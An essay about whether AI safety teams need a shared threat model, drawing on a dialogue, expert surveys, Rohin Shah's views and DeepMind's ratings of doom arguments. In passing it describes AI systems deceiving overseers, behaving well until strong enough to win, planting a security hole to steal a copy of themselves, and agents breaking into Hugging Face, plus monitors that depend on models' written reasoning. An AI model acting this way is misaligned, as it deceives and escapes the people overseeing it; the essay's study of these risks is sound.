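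People who disagree this much about the danger can evidently use each other's results. It is less clear whether they should be on the same team, and whether a growing team should persuade newcomers to accept one threat model or hire people who will dispute it.

### The argument for shared models

*Field-Building and Deep Models* is an imaginary conversation from a time when AI safety was a much smaller field. Its cautious speaker, Ben, wants the field to grow slowly so that new members understand what others have already learned. He thinks a team has to share "deep models", or detailed beliefs about how its problem works.

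Ben's reasoning depends on *inferential distance*, the number of steps of argument that separate a group's beliefs from an outsider's. He thinks the founders of a startup can end up ten or more steps away from everyone else. They then make thousands of decisions that depend on those steps, so he would want cofounders to share at least 90% of their deep models. He also applies this to support staff. An operations manager, for example, can't decide whether to spend money on food or travel for a workshop without knowing what the workshop is for.

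Suppose three people on a safety team are building a monitor for AI agents. One expects the agents to hide their plans, while the other two expect only clumsy mistakes. They will disagree about which test cases to write and when the monitor is good enough, and they may have to reopen the argument about deception each time.

But Ben's evidence is mostly an analogy with startups. A startup soon learns whether customers want its product, while a safety team doesn't get feedback that quickly. Ben also concedes that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early and very pessimistic safety group, especially want colleagues who understand their models and still disagree. That is a reason to teach newcomers the team's threat model thoroughly, but not to require them to believe it.

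### The argument for variety

Albert, who argues with Ben in the dialogue, wants the field to grow quickly and thinks it hires too many people who resemble its current members. He points to Stuart Russell, a well-known computer scientist, as someone who worked out many of the key ideas on his own.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* supports this worry by describing how many safety researchers post their findings on their own forums, depend on a few funders, and work in a handful of buildings in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. One funder, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. A researcher who doubts a popular idea may therefore be disagreeing with their funder, reviewer and housemate.

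Interpretability is the article's main example. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributed the surge of interest in one branch of interpretability to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and grantmakers. Language researchers outside the field complained that newcomers to this branch kept rediscovering existing methods. Other critics compared research on scheming AI systems to the ape-language studies of 50 years ago, in which confirmation bias and insularity misled well-meaning scientists.

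These examples are good evidence that researchers cluster around a few ideas, but weaker evidence that variety would have prevented mistakes. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers were insiders, and they moved away from their main method after poor results. A more varied field might have done so sooner, but we can't tell. Transformer also acknowledges that insularity saves time, because applicants you already know are much easier to vet and even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper.

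### Variety within teams or between them

A reader of the dialogue suggested a compromise in which members of each organization think alike but the organizations differ from one another. Each could then explore its own idea in depth while the field tried many. Someone replied by comparing this to a startup accelerator. If a startup has to get 20 steps right, ten that apply to any startup and ten that apply only to its own product, the accelerator wants its startups to agree on the ten general steps and differ on the rest.

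We can test this with invented numbers. Suppose there are ten safety teams, each relying on 20 beliefs. Each belief has an independent 90% chance of being right, and a team succeeds only if all 20 are right.

| What the ten teams have in common | Chance that at least one succeeds | Chance that all ten succeed |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 beliefs | 12% | 12% |
| Only the ten general beliefs | 34% | Under 0.01% |
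| No beliefs | 73% | Under 0.01% |

If one success is enough, variety helps a great deal, even variety in the general beliefs that the accelerator would want everyone to share. This is roughly the situation when teams are looking for a safety method that everyone can copy. But if every company has to avoid a disaster separately, variety means that some will almost certainly fail. The calculation doesn't include teams learning from each other's results, which would make variety look better.

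The compromise also suits independent nonprofits better than the safety teams inside frontier labs. There are only a few such labs, and each relies heavily on its own staff to check its models. If everyone on one of these teams makes the same mistake, a team at another lab with different beliefs may never see the evidence that would reveal it. So safety teams inside labs need more variety of belief among their own members than nonprofits do.

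### How far AI experts agree

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. About two-thirds were academics and 16% worked in industry. Only about ten were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship where Field carried out the study. Roughly 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed took part, and people with strong opinions about AI safety may have been more likely to answer.

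Many of them didn't know the field's basic ideas. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that AI systems with different goals will share subgoals. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (Field's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) By comparison, 33% had little or no familiarity with the alignment problem itself.

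People who knew these ideas tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. But the relationship was weak overall. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. It had almost no correlation with the view, accepted by 77% of participants, that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks.

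Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research. That may be true, but the correlation between knowing the research and being worried could also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the danger, or because safety researchers' jobs make them likely to be both worried and well-read.

One part of the study comes closer to testing the cause. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings, three warning about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article, and asked about their beliefs before and after. Their opinions barely changed. But only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per reading, and the effect of a few minutes of reading is weak evidence about the effect of months on a safety team.

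Shah's experience suggests that events persuade people more than arguments do. His team used to ask researchers at Google DeepMind what had changed their minds about safety. All but perhaps one named some improvement in AI abilities, such as the release of GPT-4. A team that hires a skeptic can't count on a reading list to change that person's mind.

### How far safety researchers agree

People who already work on AI safety also disagree about the main threats and what the first human-level AI will look like. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI in 2024, draws on 17 interviews conducted with safety experts from March 2023 to February 2024. Seven interviewees accepted, at least in part, the usual story in which a misaligned AI system seizes control, and two explicitly rejected it. Some were more concerned about extreme inequality, the collapse of institutions,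 or people gradually losing influence. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, but four expected something quite different.

The interviewer found more opposition to the standard views than expected, but warned readers not to treat the sample as representative. The sample may exaggerate disagreement, because the interviewer looked for people with different opinions. It also misses some disagreement, since everyone interviewed already thought AI might be an existential risk and nobody from MIRI was available. Not every topic came up in every interview, so we don't know what the other eight thought about the takeover story.

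A newer survey covers 59 attendees of an invitation-only summit on existential risk in February 2026. Their estimates of the chance that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses power by 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 14% to 50%.

One commenter called the process an echo chamber. He thought the organizers had invited people partly for their views, given them memos by prominent members of the same circle, and asked what they thought. An organizer replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. If the commenter is right about the invitations, the range of opinion among safety researchers may be even wider than the attendees' answers suggest.

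They agreed more about some priorities than about the level of risk. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more effort on preventing people from using AI to seize power. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned toward spending more on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned toward spending less. People who disagree about when AGI will arrive can therefore seem to disagree about values.

Researchers can also know each other's opinions without agreeing with them. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that alignment researchers were impressively accurate at predicting how the research community would rate research directions.

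### Why Shah is less worried

In an interview Wiblin recorded in December 2025, Shah said he had seen good arguments that AI systems could end up with dangerous goals, but none that made him expect this by default.

For example, Shah thinks training could easily end up accidentally rewarding an AI system for deceiving people. But he expects companies to train systems on tasks that last a week or perhaps a month, so a system would probably learn to cheat to get a good score within that time. Trying to take over the world would require much longer-term goals. He also expects many problems to appear in weaker systems first, where researchers can practice solving them.

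The good behavior of today's models does little to reassure him. He originally worried about systems whose reasoning people can't follow, and he didn't think current models had reached that point.

A pessimist would reply that a habit of short-term cheating could develop into longer-term goals, or that a system might behave well until it is strong enough to win. Shah accepts that both are possible, so he and the pessimist mostly disagree about how likely they are.

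Some of his reasons may have weakened since the interview. He said most of the examples of scheming he had looked into didn't resemble a competent system pursuing an ambitious goal of its own, but that was seven months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He also guessed that monitors could rely on models' written reasoning for another four or five years, but by July 2026 his team planned to focus more on cases where monitors can't rely on it.

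### What each view implies for research

Shah's team usually plans for problems it expects within the next three months to five years. He considers it hubris to think anyone could identify every problem with superintelligence in advance. A researcher who expects catastrophe by default has less reason to be patient and would put more effort into halting progress or solving the hardest problems before anyone builds superintelligence.

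| Project | On Shah's view | On a more pessimistic view |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the problems expected in the next few models | The main strategy | Useful, but the most dangerous system may allow only one attempt |
| Campaign for a halt to AI progress | First find out whether the next step is safe | Urgent, because every alternative looks fragile |
| Monitor AI agents and limit their permissions | Probably the main argument that Gemini is safe in the medium term | Limits the damage from a model that may well be misaligned |
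| Look for clear evidence of misalignment | Would change his mind | Could persuade others to stop |
| Give outside experts access to check a company's work | A better safeguard than written promises | A way to catch a company that is wrong about the danger |

The last three projects make sense on either view, so an engineer who expects disaster and one who doesn't could spend a year building the same monitor.

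Colleagues who disagree about the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI can agree on how to tackle that threat and still disagree about how to divide their time between threats. Suppose monitoring would prevent a fifth of these catastrophes, and an interpretability project would prevent a tenth. Monitoring is twice as valuable whether the risk is 5% or 50%. Suppose also that the risk of catastrophe from misuse is 10%, and a filter would prevent a fifth of those catastrophes. The filter would lower the total risk by 2 percentage points. Monitoring would lower it by 1 point if the risk from misalignment is 5%, but by 10 points if it is 50%.

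In practice, pessimists often also doubt that monitoring would work on a system much smarter than people. This disagreement is about the fifth rather than the 50%, and a team can partly test it by building monitors and trying to fool them.

### Eight colleagues and forty arguments

Shah's team has some experience with these disagreements. In August 2022, eight of its members rated more than 40 arguments by MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, for why AGI would probably kill everyone. They published their anonymous ratings in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*.

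Most agreed that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could easily take over, but most disagreed that survival requires a small group to use a powerful AI for one decisive act that stops everyone else from building a dangerous one. They were split on whether countries and companies could cooperate to avoid dangerous AI, and on whether researchers could understand a powerful system's plans.

The exercise also asked for only one rating per argument, which hid some of the disagreement. People often agreed with an argument as stated but not about how much it added to the danger. The organizers concluded that they should have collected separate ratings for the two.

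The eight still came up with one list of possible projects, including demonstrations of misalignment, better ways to track what models can do, and more interpretability research. Several of these projects would help settle their disagreements.

Three months later, several members of the team described a consensus threat model in *Clarifying AI X-risk*. In this model, as in the team's later plan, the main danger is deceptive alignment. It arises as companies scale up existing methods and important people fail to understand the warning signs. The team reached this consensus by asking which scenario would be most likely if misaligned AI did cause a catastrophe. Someone who puts the risk at 1% can give the same answer as someone who puts it at 90%, which explains how Shah, who co-wrote the paper, can lead a team whose main concern is a danger he considers unlikely.

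Even within that consensus, people differed on some details. Shah's slides, *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, divide a threat model into a *development model*, which describes how people will build AGI, and a *risk model*, which describes how it would lead to catastrophe. This division could help colleagues see where they differ. Two people who fear the same kind of deception may expect it from different kinds of systems, and would then need different experiments.

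We don't know how much these disagreements slowed the team down, but they evidently didn't stop it from working, since it kept growing and later published a joint plan.

### Goal, threat, methods and evidence

"Sharing a threat model" can mean several kinds of agreement, and a team needs some of them more than others.

| Agreement on | A possible disagreement | Does the team need to settle it? |
|---|---|---|
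| The goal | One member wants to reduce severe risks, another wants the product out sooner | Yes, at least for people who make decisions about safety |
| The threat | One member puts the risk at 5%, another at 50% | They need a common account of what could go wrong, but not of how likely it is |
| Methods | One member trusts monitoring, another trusts interpretability | Within a project, but not across the team |
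| Standards of evidence | One member thinks a single alarming transcript proves a model is scheming, another wants repeated tests | Yes |

Agreement on evidence seems most important for a team that disagrees about the threat, because it gives members a way to change each other's minds. Shah likes the idea that people with opposite views can work on an experiment together, each expecting it to prove them right. But this only works if they agree beforehand on what each result would mean.

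Suppose a model adds a security hole to some code during a test. A pessimist may see a plan to escape, while an optimist may see a careless mistake or a model role-playing a villain. Before the test, they could agree to check whether the model later uses the hole, hides it from reviewers, or adds similar holes in unrelated tasks. Shah has said that catching a model planting a hole to steal a copy of itself would be "a big deal", so he and a pessimist might easily agree on such a list.

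A team can also apply its standards unevenly. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company required much less support for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its dangers. The critics of scheming research suspected safety researchers of the opposite bias. Colleagues who doubt a threat are well placed to notice weak evidence for it, which is one reason to be careful about screening people for belief in that threat.

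The likelihood of catastrophe matters most when someone has to decide whether to release a model. Shah's team at Google cannot veto a release. If he thought a model was unsafe, he would tell his manager, who could recommend against a launch, and the chief executive could overrule them both. A leader who thinks catastrophe unlikely may reasonably want stronger evidence before warning that a model is unsafe. The team could reduce its dependence on one person's estimate by deciding, before testing a model, which results would lead it to recommend a delay.

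Even when a team leaves a question open, its members need to know what the others think. One reader of *Field-Building and Deep Models* pointed out that Russell might have understood MIRI's arguments and rejected them, or might never have absorbed them. Russell hadn't written down his own view in enough detail for anyone to tell. A growing team will have the same trouble with new hires unless it asks them. It could have each one write a page in their first week, before reading what their colleagues wrote, on how they think AI could cause a catastrophe, how likely that is, and what would change their mind.
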